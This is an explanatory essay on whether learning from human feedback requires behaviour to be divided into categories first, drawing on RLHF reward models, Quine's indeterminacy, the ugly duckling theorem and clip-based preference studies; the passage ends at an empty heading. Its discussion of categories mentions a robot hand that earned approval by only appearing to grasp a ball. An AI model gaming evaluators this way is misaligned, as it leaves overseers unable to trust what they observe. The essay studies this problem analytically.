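# Whether Learning from Feedback Requires Behaviour to Be Divided into Categories First

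## What feedback is, and what it would mean to divide behaviour first

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an artificial system on people's judgements of what it does. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error towards a higher numerical score, called the reward. Ordinarily a designer writes the rule that computes the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write that rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a household robot and a car that drives itself through a busy city. RLHF replaces the designer's rule with one that a program estimates from human judgements. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and it is now one of several stages in training a language model. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, places it alongside training on example answers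 and training on problems whose solutions a program can check.

Feedback is a person's judgement of behaviour. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines six types: a person may rate a piece of behaviour from 1 to 10, compare two pieces, demonstrate the task, correct a flawed attempt, judge a set of features, or compare two such sets. In practice, almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps any ratings separately, as Nathan Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject.

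A person who picks one answer over another approves of something about it, such as its accuracy, tone or length, but the pick alone doesn't show which. A learner may therefore learn nothing from the pick unless behaviour is already divided into the kinds of thing a person could be judging. Or it may be able to start without these kinds and form them from many picks.

### Learning from comparisons, step by step

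A system produces two pieces of behaviour in the same situation, such as two clips of a simulated robot or two answers to one question, and a person chooses between them. Some interfaces let the person say how much better the chosen one is, but developers usually reduce the reply to "chosen" and "rejected" before they train on it. They collect many such choices from many people.

They then fit a reward model, which is a model that gives any piece of behaviour a score. For text it is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

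P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two pieces of behaviour. In the original version each item has a positive strength, and the chance that A wins is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as exp(r) turns that fraction into the formula above.

Suppose A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.2. The difference is 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1/(1 + 0.33) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that a person will choose A about 75% of the time. Scores of 102.3 and 101.2 would give the same 75%, because the formula uses only the difference. Equal scores give 50%. The formula allows for error and whim, since it predicts that someone for whom A is better by 1.1 points will still choose B about one time in four.

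The training program fits the reward model by adjusting the numbers inside it to reduce a total penalty. For each recorded choice, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If the model gave A a probability of 75%, the penalty is about 0.29 if the person chose A and about 1.39 if the person chose B. Each comparison therefore pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's. The push is three times as strong if the person chose B, because the model had given B a probability of only 25%.

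This formula contains one overall score for each of the two answers, with no separate terms for accuracy or tone. How the reward model works internally determines which properties of the winning answer get the credit. Lambert makes a related complaint that a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the judge's culture and the interface the judge used.

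In the last step, the system generates new behaviour, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the generic procedure as two repeating phases, reward learning and then reinforcement learning. People judge only a sample of the system's behaviour, and the reward model scores the rest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that after reinforcement learning a system may produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If the reward model rewards the wrong property, the mistake will show in those answers.

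### Two answers about a drug dose

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. Answer A states the right limit, runs to three paragraphs, opens courteously and cites a source. Answer B states a wrong limit in one curt line with no source. The person comparing them chooses A.

A differs from B in four ways: it is correct, it is longer, it is more polite, and it cites a source. The approval could be for any one of these properties alone (four possibilities), any two together (six), any three (four) or all four (one). That makes 15 possibilities, or 2⁴ − 1, and a single choice is compatible with all of them. This count understates the learner's problem because it assumes that somebody has already listed the properties. Two real answers would also differ in vocabulary, layout, sentence rhythm and many other ways that nobody would think to list.

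The example is made up, but raters do respond to properties like these, and there is plenty of evidence that they respond to length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed ratings of 29,347 answers from 21 language models. The ratings came from 1,396 people in late 2023, who had first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Length, formatting and the language of refusal, which people had not been asked about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures designed to capture the qualities they had been asked about. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform where users compare answers to scientific questions, longer answers also tended to win, though the tendency was weaker than on three other comparison platforms.

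Findings on citations are mixed. On *Search Arena* (2025), where users compare models that can search the web, citations that supported the claim raised an answer's chances of being preferred (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations raised them almost as much (0.27). *SciArena*, by contrast, reports that its users favoured relevant and correctly attributed sources. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. So one group of people may approve of an answer because it cites a source, while another group checks whether the source fits.

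Correctness influences raters less than one would hope. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists preferring a fluent wrong answer to a right one among the common errors in preference data. There is only indirect evidence that politeness influences raters. The RLHF Book attributes the warm manner of current models to RLHF, which would be hard to explain if raters never rewarded warmth.

### Object, evaluation and category

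The object of feedback is the part or property of the behaviour that the judgement is about. The evaluation is how good or bad the person takes that object to be. If the person chose answer A for its accuracy, the object is its accuracy and the evaluation is favourable. A category is a property that groups pieces of behaviour, as "polite" groups answer A with other courteous answers. In formulas, a category is called a feature. Categories matter because a learner can use them to apply what it has learned to new cases. Approval of one answer's accuracy helps with the next question only if the learner has some way of treating accurate answers as alike.

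A property can correlate with approval without being what people approve of. Readers may reward long answers because length makes an answer seem well informed, in which case they value informativeness and treat length only as a sign of it. Chen and colleagues report evidence for both possibilities. People who said they cared about a quality favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but did not favour answers that scored higher on the corresponding text measure. This suggests they were judging the perceived quality. But people whose written comments asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight in their ratings, so length itself seems to be something they were judging.

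The object of feedback may even be missing from the behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching the video sometimes approved because they believed the hand had grasped the ball, when it was only in front of it. Lang and Forré propose to treat the approval as feedback on what the person believed had happened, and for this they assume that the person already thinks in terms of a finite set of features. This assumption is about the person judging, and it leaves open whether the learner must start with the same features. They concede that nobody has an explicit specification of the human set.

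*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) defines a processed piece of feedback as a mapping from a target to a value. A raw reaction, such as a click, a remark or a grimace, has to be converted into this form before it can update the reward model. The conversion is trivial for a click. For a spoken remark, a simple translator would be a program that classifies the sentiment as −1, 0 or +1. The judgement needs a target before learning starts, but the target need not be a category. It can be as large as a whole episode of behaviour. When someone compares two answers about a drug, the targets are the two complete answers, and the feedback doesn't specify what the person liked in them.

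The same example shows why "dividing behaviour" is ambiguous. It can mean cutting an answer in time, into sentences or reasoning steps, and collecting a judgement on each. The stretch that one judgement applies to is the unit of behaviour. It can also mean grouping behaviour into kinds, such as correct and incorrect, or polite and rude. Both surveys of feedback treat these separately, Kaufmann and colleagues as granularity and abstraction, and Metz and colleagues as temporal granularity and content level. The two vary independently. A person can mark the third sentence as bad without naming any property, or praise the politeness of the whole answer without singling out a sentence. Every method needs units, even if the only unit is the whole answer, so requiring them is close to trivial, and the dispute worth having is about categories.

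### What "prior" can mean

To say that categories are prior to feedback is to make one of at least three claims.

Dividing behaviour into categories "first" can mean that the categories come earlier in training. Language models go through a long period of pretraining on text before anyone shows them a human comparison, and they may learn to distinguish polite from rude during that time. It can also mean that the categories are built into the learner, as when an engineer writes "distance from the table" into a robot's program as one of the quantities its scores may depend on. Or it can mean logical presupposition, where one thing cannot hold unless another does. A sale presupposes a purchase in this sense, even though the two happen at the same time.

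One of these claims can be true when another is false, but evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another. What a model learns in pretraining comes before the feedback but isn't built in, and the fact that it came first doesn't show that it had to. Presupposition doesn't imply any order of events. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) is a useful example because its title sounds like a claim about order. It describes a person standing in a bike lane while waiting to cross the road. An observer who never considers that this person may be unaware of the bike lane could conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle. Any sound conclusion about what the person wants therefore depends on a view of the person's concepts. But the proposed method estimates the concepts and the wants at the same time, from the same observed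 behaviour, so the "prerequisite" is a presupposition rather than an earlier stage.

### Two requirements and three rivals

The strong requirement is that explicit categories must be fixed before feedback can teach anything. "Before" means earlier in training or built in, and "explicit" means that the learner has something that works as a list, with a value for each piece of behaviour on each item. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a system that does work like this, a robot that learns preferences over listed features. The robot separates features that earlier teaching has settled, features that are still underspecified, and irrelevant features, and it can ask people to attend only to the underspecified ones. When it does, a comparison between two options that match on those features gives it no information. If a learner of this kind had only length and politeness left to settle,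 it would learn nothing from comparing two answers about a drug that matched on both, even if one recommended a dangerous dose. The example shows how much such a system depends on its list, but not that every learner needs one.

The weak requirement is only that the learner already has an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Examples are a tendency to favour simple rules and a tendency to give similar scores to similar texts. Neither involves a list or a name for anything, so a learner can meet the weak requirement without meeting the strong one. A list is also not enough by itself. A learner with all four properties of answer A on its list still has 15 possible readings of the choice, and something other than the list has to favour one of them.

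Three views oppose the strong requirement. One is that feedback itself forms the categories, because a learner that has to predict thousands of choices comes to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when the distinction helps it predict. The RLHF Book can seem to assume this when it describes a reward model, which is given no list of features, as learning which features of a text are better than others. But that reward model starts out as a language model already trained on a great deal of text, so its success does not show where the features came from.

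A more moderate rival view is that the learner infers categories and values together, using each to help determine the other, as in the bike-lane case. Its supporters can accept that judgements presuppose categories and still deny that the categories have to be settled first.

The most radical rival view is that dividing behaviour into categories cannot be separated from evaluating it. Someone with no sense of what people welcome in an answer probably could not sort answers into helpful and unhelpful, or pick out the condescending ones. If most of the categories that matter are like this, the strong requirement cannot be met, because behaviour cannot be fully divided before any of it is evaluated.

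None of these rivals has to reject the weak requirement. The strong one should in principle be the easiest to refute, since a single learner that began without explicit categories and still learned from feedback would be enough. In practice, whether a learner refutes it will depend largely on what counts as "explicit". A pretrained language model has no written list of categories, but it may encode the difference between a polite answer and a rude one well enough to do the same job as a list. People who agree about everything that happens inside such a model could still disagree about whether its categories came first.

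## Why approval alone does not settle what was approved

Philosophers and psychologists met this problem decades before anyone trained a reward model. Their arguments, put together, make a case in four steps:

1. An approval fits several accounts of what the person approved.
2. Further approvals remove some of these accounts, but some wrong ones remain.
3. A learner that applies past judgements to new behaviour must therefore already favour some accounts over others.
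4. It can favour some accounts only if it has already divided behaviour into categories.

The first three steps together imply the weak requirement, that a learner needs an inductive bias. The strong requirement, that explicit categories must come first, also depends on the fourth step.

### The linguist and the rabbit

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

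The linguist has to ask questions as well as listen. Suppose the language has three words that in fact mean "animal", "white" and "rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit will volunteer one of them, and the linguist can't tell that the speaker would have agreed to the other two. So he says "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. To guess which of the replies "Evet" and "Yok" means yes, he repeats the speaker's own remarks back to him and sees which word he gets.

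The linguist is in much the same position as a reward model. He observes a situation and a yes or no, and has to work out what the yes was about. A yes to a brown rabbit rules out "white", and a no to a dog rules out "animal". Suppose he eventually learns every kind of situation in which the speaker would say yes, and finds that an English speaker would say yes to "Rabbit?" in exactly the same situations.

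Quine claims that the linguist still doesn't know what the word refers to. It might apply to rabbits, to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life, or to parts still attached to a rabbit. It might also name the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or the abstract property of rabbithood. Wherever one of these is present, so are the others, so the linguist can't point at one without pointing at them all.

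The linguist could try to rule out rabbit stages by asking whether this is the same gavagai as the one a minute ago, since one stage would have given way to another by then. But to ask this, he must already have translated "is the same as". If the native phrase he uses means "is a stage of the same animal as", a yes also fits rabbit stages. Quine thinks a translator could always rescue a rival reading by making similar adjustments elsewhere. He admits that he can't produce two complete rival translations of a real language, because the second would require repeating all the work of translation. His case rests on reflection about what the evidence could be.

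### Too little evidence, or nothing to find

The linguist in the rabbit story faces two different problems. While he is still deciding between "white" and "rabbit", he has too little evidence and can gather more. Quine treats the linguist's guess about the whole sentence "Gavagai" as a genuine hypothesis, true or false whether or not anyone checks it. But when the linguist chooses between rabbits and rabbit stages, Quine holds that there is nothing for him to be right or wrong about. Bostrom (1995) stresses in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that Quine's thesis has nothing to do with translation being hard or evidence running out.

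In physics, Quine accepts that the world is one way or another even where no observation could settle which. George (2014) explains in *Quine's Indeterminacy* that Quine treats reference differently. For Quine, to say that "gavagai" refers to rabbits is only to adopt a translation that pairs "gavagai" with "rabbit", not to describe a hidden relation between words and things. If two translations account equally well for everything that speakers do, there is no further fact that makes one of them right and the other wrong.

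In the painkiller example, the rater chose the answer that was correct, long, polite and sourced. Whether the rater cares about correctness or length is an ordinary question that needs more evidence. Developers can get that evidence by showing the rater a long answer with the wrong limit and a short one with the right limit, and seeing which the rater chooses.

One could ask, as Quine might, whether the rater approves of the answer or of the answer's attached parts. No possible comparison could separate the two. But a reward model would give any particular answer the same score under either reading, so nobody who only wants good scores has to choose. A reward model is damaged when two properties coincide in everything that raters happen to see but differ elsewhere. For example, the robot hand only seemed to have grasped the ball. There was a fact about whether it held the ball, and a second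 camera would have shown it.

The first step of the argument requires only that evidence is often insufficient, so it holds whether or not Quine's larger claim is true. Philosophers have disputed that larger claim. Bostrom objects that Quine never says precisely what counts as evidence for a translation, so the thesis is as vague as his notion of evidence. He concludes that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and probably not very great.

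Quine's account relies entirely on assent and dissent, which he insists are publicly observable, so assent can't be a private feeling of agreement. He once suggested identifying it with activity in the muscles, including those of speech, but George points out that bystanders can't normally see that either. Developers who give raters a button avoid part of this problem because anyone can observe a click. They still have to assume that the click expresses approval of the thing they asked about. Quine gives an example of how such an assumption can fail. A speaker who can plainly see a rabbit's ears might say no to "Gavagai?" because he thinks the linguist wants to shoot the rabbit and he sees that it is badly placed for a shot.

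### Armstrong's reply

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI alignment, thinks that "gavagai" poses no real problem for anyone who can make enough observations. Let G be the symbol that becomes active in the speaker's brain when he says the word. If the speaker's people take rabbits as omens, "gavagai" might mean "there will be a storm tonight". More observations will show whether G predicts rabbits or storms better, so experiment can decide between the two readings. If no experiment in any setting the speaker would ever meet could separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part", Armstrong is content to call them synonyms. The two might still differ in some very strange setting, but then we wouldn't know whether the speaker had meant one of them all along or was stretching the word to cover a new case.

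Armstrong also suggests looking further inside the speaker's brain. It may have one variable that corresponds to "part of an animal" and another that corresponds to "undetached", and we could check whether both become active together with G. A follower of Quine would ask how we know that the first variable stands for animal parts rather than for something that always accompanies them, which is the original problem again. Quine partly anticipated Armstrong's suggestion. He grants that a bilingual person's way of matching sentences may exist somewhere in the nerves, but replies that another bilingual could match them differently while speaking each language in just the same way.

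Armstrong's reply works for properties that vary separately in ordinary life, such as correctness and length. It is less useful for a reward model than for a neuroscientist, because the reward model receives the rater's click but no data from the rater's brain. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in a separate theorem that even a complete record of the rater's choices would not be enough to recover what the rater values without some assumption about how the rater chooses.

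### What a child needs in order to learn "red"

Quine thought learning was still possible, and his account of how children do it is more useful here than his rabbit example. He borrows it largely from the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner. A baby babbles "Mama" when its mother's face happens to be near. The mother is delighted and rewards the baby, which becomes more likely to say "Mama" when her face appears again.

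Quine supposes that a sudden breeze and the sound of the word itself were present along with the face. The reward strengthens the baby's tendency to say "Mama" in response to all three. The link with the breeze fades because saying "Mama" in later breezes brings no reward. The link with the sound survives because adults applaud a child who seems to repeat a word. Repeated feedback can therefore sort out many such links without help, and anyone who argues that behaviour must be divided into categories first should grant this.

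Approval can shape later behaviour only if later occasions count as repetitions of earlier ones, even though they are never identical. Two views of the same face, for example, always differ. If a child found a new red thing no more like earlier red things than a blue thing was, rewards for saying "red" at the earlier ones would not help it name the new one. Quine concludes that the child must already sense some stimulations as more alike than others, and he calls this arrangement a quality space. An experimenter can map it by rewarding the child for saying "red" at crimson, discouraging the word at yellow, and then showing the child pink and orange. If the child says "red" to pink but not to orange, crimson is closer to pink than to orange in that child's quality space.

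Quine also warns that the tests are themselves training, so the experimenter may be measuring a space that the tests created. He suggests varying the order of the tests and checking whether the results for different children are still alike.

Quine (1969) generalises the claim in *Natural Kinds*. Learning a word depends on two resemblances: the present circumstances must resemble earlier ones in which people used the word, and the present sound must resemble earlier sounds. Animal habits depend on resemblance too. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If it did not already treat some qualities as more alike than others, everything would be equally like the circle and it could never form a habit.

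Quine requires only that the child sense some things as more alike than others, which is the weak requirement stated for children. The child doesn't need an idea of redness, and Quine says we have no reason to think the red things were united under any idea before the training. Nor does the sense of resemblance have to stay fixed. In a passage that the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he describes it as a probable product of natural selection that changes as a person matures and again under the influence of science. One comment on the post proposes that we inherit a disposition to form standards of similarity, not the standards themselves. The requirement would still hold in that case, because the disposition would then be the bias.

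### The ugly duckling theorem

A learner cannot work out how similar things are just by counting the properties they share. Quine denies in *Natural Kinds* that shared membership of sets could ever define similarity. In the same year, the physicist Satosi Watanabe published a proof known as the ugly duckling theorem, because it implies that, by this measure, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

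Suppose there are n distinct objects, and a class is any group of them, including the empty group and the group of all n. Each object is either in a class or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ classes. If a class contains two particular objects, x and y, each of the other n − 2 objects can still be in or out, so 2ⁿ⁻² classes contain both. This count doesn't depend on which two objects x and y are, so every pair has the same number of classes in common.

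With four objects there are 16 classes, and every pair shares four. Let A be the good answer about the painkiller and B the curt, wrong one. Let C be a copy of A with one comma moved, and let D be a recipe for onion soup. A and C are together in these classes:

{A, C}, {A, B, C}, {A, C, D}, {A, B, C, D}

And A and D are together in these:

{A, D}, {A, B, D}, {A, C, D}, {A, B, C, D}

By this count, the near-perfect copy of A is no more like A than the soup recipe is. Counting the classes that exclude both objects doesn't change this, because every pair has 2ⁿ⁻² of those as well.

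Anyone who dismisses {A, D} as a silly class that shouldn't count may be right, but is already preferring some classes to others. If {A, C} counts for ten and every other class for one, then A and C have a shared total of 13, while A and D still have 4, and the copy now comes out as more similar. Psychologists have made the same point with a zebra, which resembles a barber's pole more than a horse if "striped" gets enough weight.

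The theorem assumes that every possible class counts equally. This assumption isn't meant to describe real learners, none of which work that way. The theorem is useful because it shows how little would be left of resemblance if a learner did count every class equally.

### The same count applied to feedback

Watanabe's theorem is about similarity, but a few more lines of counting turn it into a result about learning. Suppose that a person approves of some of the four texts and disapproves of the rest, so that the texts they approve of form one of the 16 classes. The person now tells the learner that they approve of A and disapprove of B. Four of the classes contain A and leave out B:

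{A}, {A, C}, {A, D}, {A, C, D}

Two of the four possible sets contain C, and two contain D. A learner that treats the four as equally likely gives C a 50% chance of being approved, even though it has just received approval for a text that differs from C by a comma.

Even if this learner remembers every judgement perfectly, more feedback teaches it nothing about behaviour the person hasn't judged. If there are n pieces of behaviour and the person has judged m of them, 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ classes still fit, and half of those include any given unjudged piece while half exclude it. After 999 judgements out of 1,000, two classes still fit, and they differ on the last piece. The second and third steps of the argument rest on this result, and I think it is the strongest support for either. It holds for any learner, whereas Quine was describing children.

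Most feedback comes as comparisons, which require a small correction to the result. The person could rank the four texts from best to worst in 24 ways. If the person prefers A to B, 12 of these rankings are left. C ranks above D in six of them, but A ranks above C in eight, because a text that has been preferred once is more likely to be near the top.

So this learner does generalise a little, because it assumes that a person's preferences form a single line from worst to best. The Bradley–Terry formula makes the same assumption when it gives each piece of behaviour one score. This is a weak inductive bias, since the learner still gives A the same odds, eight to four, against a near-copy of A as against the soup recipe.

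### Whether reward could do the grouping

Skinner's followers answered that reward itself groups behaviour into kinds. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever might press it first with its left paw, then with its right paw, then with its nose. The movements have little in common, but they are one kind of response because they all work the lever and bring food.

Skinner approached this position in a 1935 paper on the generic nature of stimulus and response. He later summed up part of it by saying that nobody can observe a reflex on a single occasion (reproduced in B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, 2019). One press of the lever doesn't show what class it belongs to. In the same paper, he set the rule that a property doesn't define a class until an experiment has shown that it does (appears in B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 34*). In his 1953 book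 *Science and Human Behavior*, he made the bolder claim that a response's consequences are what make it similar to another. Applied to a language model, this would mean that good answers are simply the ones that raters reward, and that nobody has to describe the class beforehand.

The lever determines which movements earn food, but not which movements become more frequent afterwards, and a learner's generalisation consists in the latter. After 20 rewarded presses with the left paw, a rat might press more with either paw, press more with only the left, or just spend more time on that side of the box. The reward was the same in every case, so the difference has to come from the rat. Skinner's own rule about experiments makes sense only if the reward leaves open which movements will become more frequent. Quine, who adopted most of Skinner's account, added the quality space for the same reason.

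Noam Chomsky raised a different objection to the account in his 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*. Skinner explained a remark as a response controlled by some property of the speaker's surroundings. If someone looks at a red chair and says "red", the controlling property is redness, and if they say "chair", it is the property of being a chair. Chomsky pointed out that someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch", as Skinner would expect, but might equally say that it clashes with the wallpaper, that it is hanging too low, or that it reminds them of a camping trip. We can find a property to match each remark, but only after we have heard it, so the explanation can't predict what the speaker will say.

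The claim that reward reinforces whatever property earned it has the same problem. After watching a system produce longer and longer answers, we can say that the reward reinforced length. But if the rewarded answers were also more accurate, we couldn't have said so from the rewards alone. Chomsky's objection means that Skinner needs a separate account of which properties a given learner picks up. Chomsky suspected that children bring a good deal of structure to learning language, but his objection doesn't depend on that, and it doesn't establish that the structure consists of categories.

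John Garcia and Robert Koelling provided evidence for such an account in 1966 with an experiment on thirsty rats. The rats drank flavoured water from a spout, and every lick also set off a flash of light and a clicking noise, so the taste came at the same time as the light and noise. The researchers then made some of the rats ill, with X-rays or lithium chloride, and gave others electric shocks. Afterwards they tested the cues separately, offering the rats flavoured water without the light and noise, and plain water with them.

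The rats that had been ill avoided the flavoured water but kept drinking the "bright, noisy" water. The rats that had received shocks did the opposite. If rats associated punishment with everything that accompanied the act, both groups should have avoided both kinds of water. The result also can't be explained by one cue being fainter than the other, because each cue was more effective under one of the punishments. The rats already tended to connect illness with taste, and shock with sights and sounds, which makes good sense for an animal whose food can poison it.

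The rats' bias also goes beyond the quality space Quine asked for, which measures how similar one stimulation is to another. The rats were biased to link certain kinds of cue with certain kinds of consequence, and one fixed scale of resemblance between cues would not have predicted that.

### From a bias to categories

We know from the counting argument that every learner needs a bias to generalise. The findings on children and rats are evidence that some animals have such a bias, and of what it is like. The fourth step, from a bias to categories, still needs an argument.

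A very simple learner can generalise from feedback without first dividing behaviour into categories. Suppose a person approves one path taken by a robot's hand and disapproves another. The learner stores both paths. When it meets a new one, it measures how far the hand is from each stored path at matching moments, takes the average, and copies the verdict on the nearer path. If the new path is on average 3 centimetres from the approved one and 11 from the disapproved one, the learner approves it. This method, called nearest neighbour, meets the weak requirement because it has a bias towards treating nearby paths alike. It does not meet the strong requirement, because it has no category such as "smooth" or "close to the table", yet after two judgements it can judge paths that nobody has shown it before.

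The method doesn't need the hand's position at each moment, because a learner given only a table of distances between pairs of paths will reach the same verdicts. A defender of categories could say that each position is a feature, so a learner that was given positions had a list all along. By that standard, any record of behaviour would count as a set of categories, and the strong requirement would mean only that a learner must be able to take in what it is learning about.

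A better objection is that a single measure of distance can't serve for every word. Quine noticed that a child learning "ball" must treat a red ball as closer to a green ball than to a red kerchief, while the same child learning "red" must treat it as closer to the kerchief. The child needs distances in different respects, such as colour and shape, and these respects begin to look a lot like categories. A system meant to learn many different things from people's approval will probably need something similar. Still, a learner with only one distance does learn something from feedback, even if it learns some things badly, whereas the strong requirement implies that it can't learn anything.

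The painkiller example shows how badly the learner might generalise. Suppose the distance between two answers is the number of characters that differ. An answer identical to A except for one digit in the dose is then almost as close to A as an answer can be, so the bias that lets the learner generalise also leads it to approve that answer, even if the new dose is an overdose.

People, at least, may start with categories. Quine supposed that children are born with a sense of similarity but have to learn where one apple stops and the next begins. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), a computer file with the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disputes this. Children find "apple" easier than "yellow", despite their parents' efforts to teach them colours. They probably divide the world into objects well before they have language, and perhaps from birth. If that is right, it helps to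 explain why a linguist never seriously considers rabbit stages. But this is a claim about human infants, and other learners could start from something else.

The notes also suggest an engineering use for this. A baby presumably takes a black raven as support for "all ravens are black", but not a green leaf, although the leaf is an instance of the logically equivalent "all non-black things are non-ravens". The notes propose giving a robot a similar bias by restricting the language it uses for hypotheses, so that it needn't be able to express the statement about non-black things. Explicit categories are one way to give a bias to a system that learns from feedback, and they have the advantage that an engineer can read them.

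## How behaviour is cut into the units that feedback is attached to

The nearest-neighbour learner worked from two complete paths of a robot's hand, so somebody had already decided where each path started and stopped. A person watching a robot for an hour could judge the whole hour or any two seconds of it. The choice affects how much can be learned from each judgement, and researchers have made it in very different ways.

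### Comparing short clips

Most later work on comparisons follows the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People watched pairs of video clips of simulated robots or Atari games, each clip one to two seconds long. They picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said that they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers threw the pair out.

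The reward model scores every step, meaning one situation and the action the system took in it. A clip's score is the sum of its step scores, and the sums for the two clips being compared replace the two answers' scores in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Because a sum doesn't depend on order, a robot that stumbles and then recovers gets the same total as one that moves well and then stumbles, if their steps have the same scores. Christiano and colleagues note that this amounts to treating the person as indifferent to when things happen within a clip.

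Simulated robots trained with about 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as those trained on each task's real reward. Without anyone writing a reward formula for a backflip, a hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

The researchers set the length of the clips by timing the raters. With very short clips, raters needed a while to work out what was going on. With longer ones, the time they took grew in proportion to the clip's length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest length at which this was true. They also tried single frames on the robot tasks, and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. The system learned more from a longer clip, but less per frame. The length of one or two seconds was therefore a compromise with human attention, and nobody claimed that behaviour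 naturally divides there. In the game Qbert, where the system never got past the first level with human feedback, the researchers suspected that short clips were too confusing to judge.

### What a total leaves open

Suppose a clip has three steps and a total score of 3. The steps could score 1, 1 and 1, or 0, 3 and 0. The formula uses only the total, so comparing this clip with others cannot show which set of scores is right.

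Comparing overlapping clips can narrow down the scores of individual steps. When people compare steps 1–3 of a four-step recording with steps 2–4, the scores of steps 2 and 3 cancel out, leaving only the difference between steps 1 and 4. If people choose each clip half the time, steps 1 and 4 must have the same score. This rules out scores of 0, 3, 0, 1, under which people would choose the first clip only 27% of the time, but it doesn't rule out 0, 3, 0, 0.

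Adding more overlapping clips of the same length never fully determines the score of each step. In a longer recording, the repeating pattern 0, 3, 0, 0, 3, 0 gives every run of three steps a total of 3, exactly as a row of ones does. Clips of two steps would distinguish the patterns, because people would prefer steps 1–2 to steps 3–4 about 95% of the time under the repeating pattern, but only half the time under the row of ones. It also helps the learner if the same step appears in other recordings with different neighbours. But a robot is almost never in exactly the same situation twice, so the learner has to give similar steps similar scores. This is the weak requirement again, since the learner needs an inductive bias to divide credit within a clip as well as to extend credit to new clips.

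The gap matters because developers usually then reward the system step by step, using step scores that the comparisons did not determine. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, call this a mismatch between how the scores are learned from people's judgements and how developers then use them. Their method updates the system on whole clips, so it relies only on their total scores, and they report better results than established methods on simulated robot tasks.

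### Judging a clip by its shortfall

People may not judge a clip by its total at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that they judge how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. The technical name for this shortfall is regret. Write V for the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation. When actions have predictable results, the two formulas are:

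regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

In a hypothetical example, a delivery van loses one point for every move until it reaches its destination. It starts four moves away, so V(start) is −4. It makes two moves towards the destination in clip 1 and two moves away from it in clip 2.

| | Sum of rewards | V(end) | Regret |
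|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1, towards | −2 | −2 | −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 |
| Clip 2, away | −2 | −6 | −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4 |

The summed-reward formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being chosen, because both totals are −2. The regret formula gives clip 1 a 98% chance, which is surely closer to what people would choose.

The summed-reward formula also cannot distinguish between some reward schemes that favour different behaviour. Suppose every step is worth two points more, so that the van earns a point per move instead of losing one. Every two-step clip gains four points, so the differences between clips and the predicted choices stay the same, but the van now does best by never arriving. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons made according to regret would reveal which behaviour is best, while those made according to summed reward sometimes would not.

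To see which formula describes people better, researchers recruited participants online and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50, with smaller gains and losses for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

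The researchers scored each formula by its average penalty on choices it had not been fitted to (lower is better). Guessing scored 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57. Regret therefore did modestly better than summed reward, which corresponds to giving the choice a person actually made a probability of roughly 57% instead of 54%. When the researchers trained reward models on the preferences, regret led to near-perfect driving more often than summed reward if there were few preferences, and both formulas led to it if there were many. Because the participants had been taught the scoring rule, they were better placed to recognise a good move than most people who judge an unfamiliar robot.

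Regret depends on how much the van could have earned from its starting point and how much it can still earn from where it stopped, and the clip shows neither. The clip's boundaries therefore don't fully determine what the feedback is about. Two raters can watch the same two seconds and click the same button, one because of what happened and the other because of how well the driver decided.

### Answers, spans, steps and tokens

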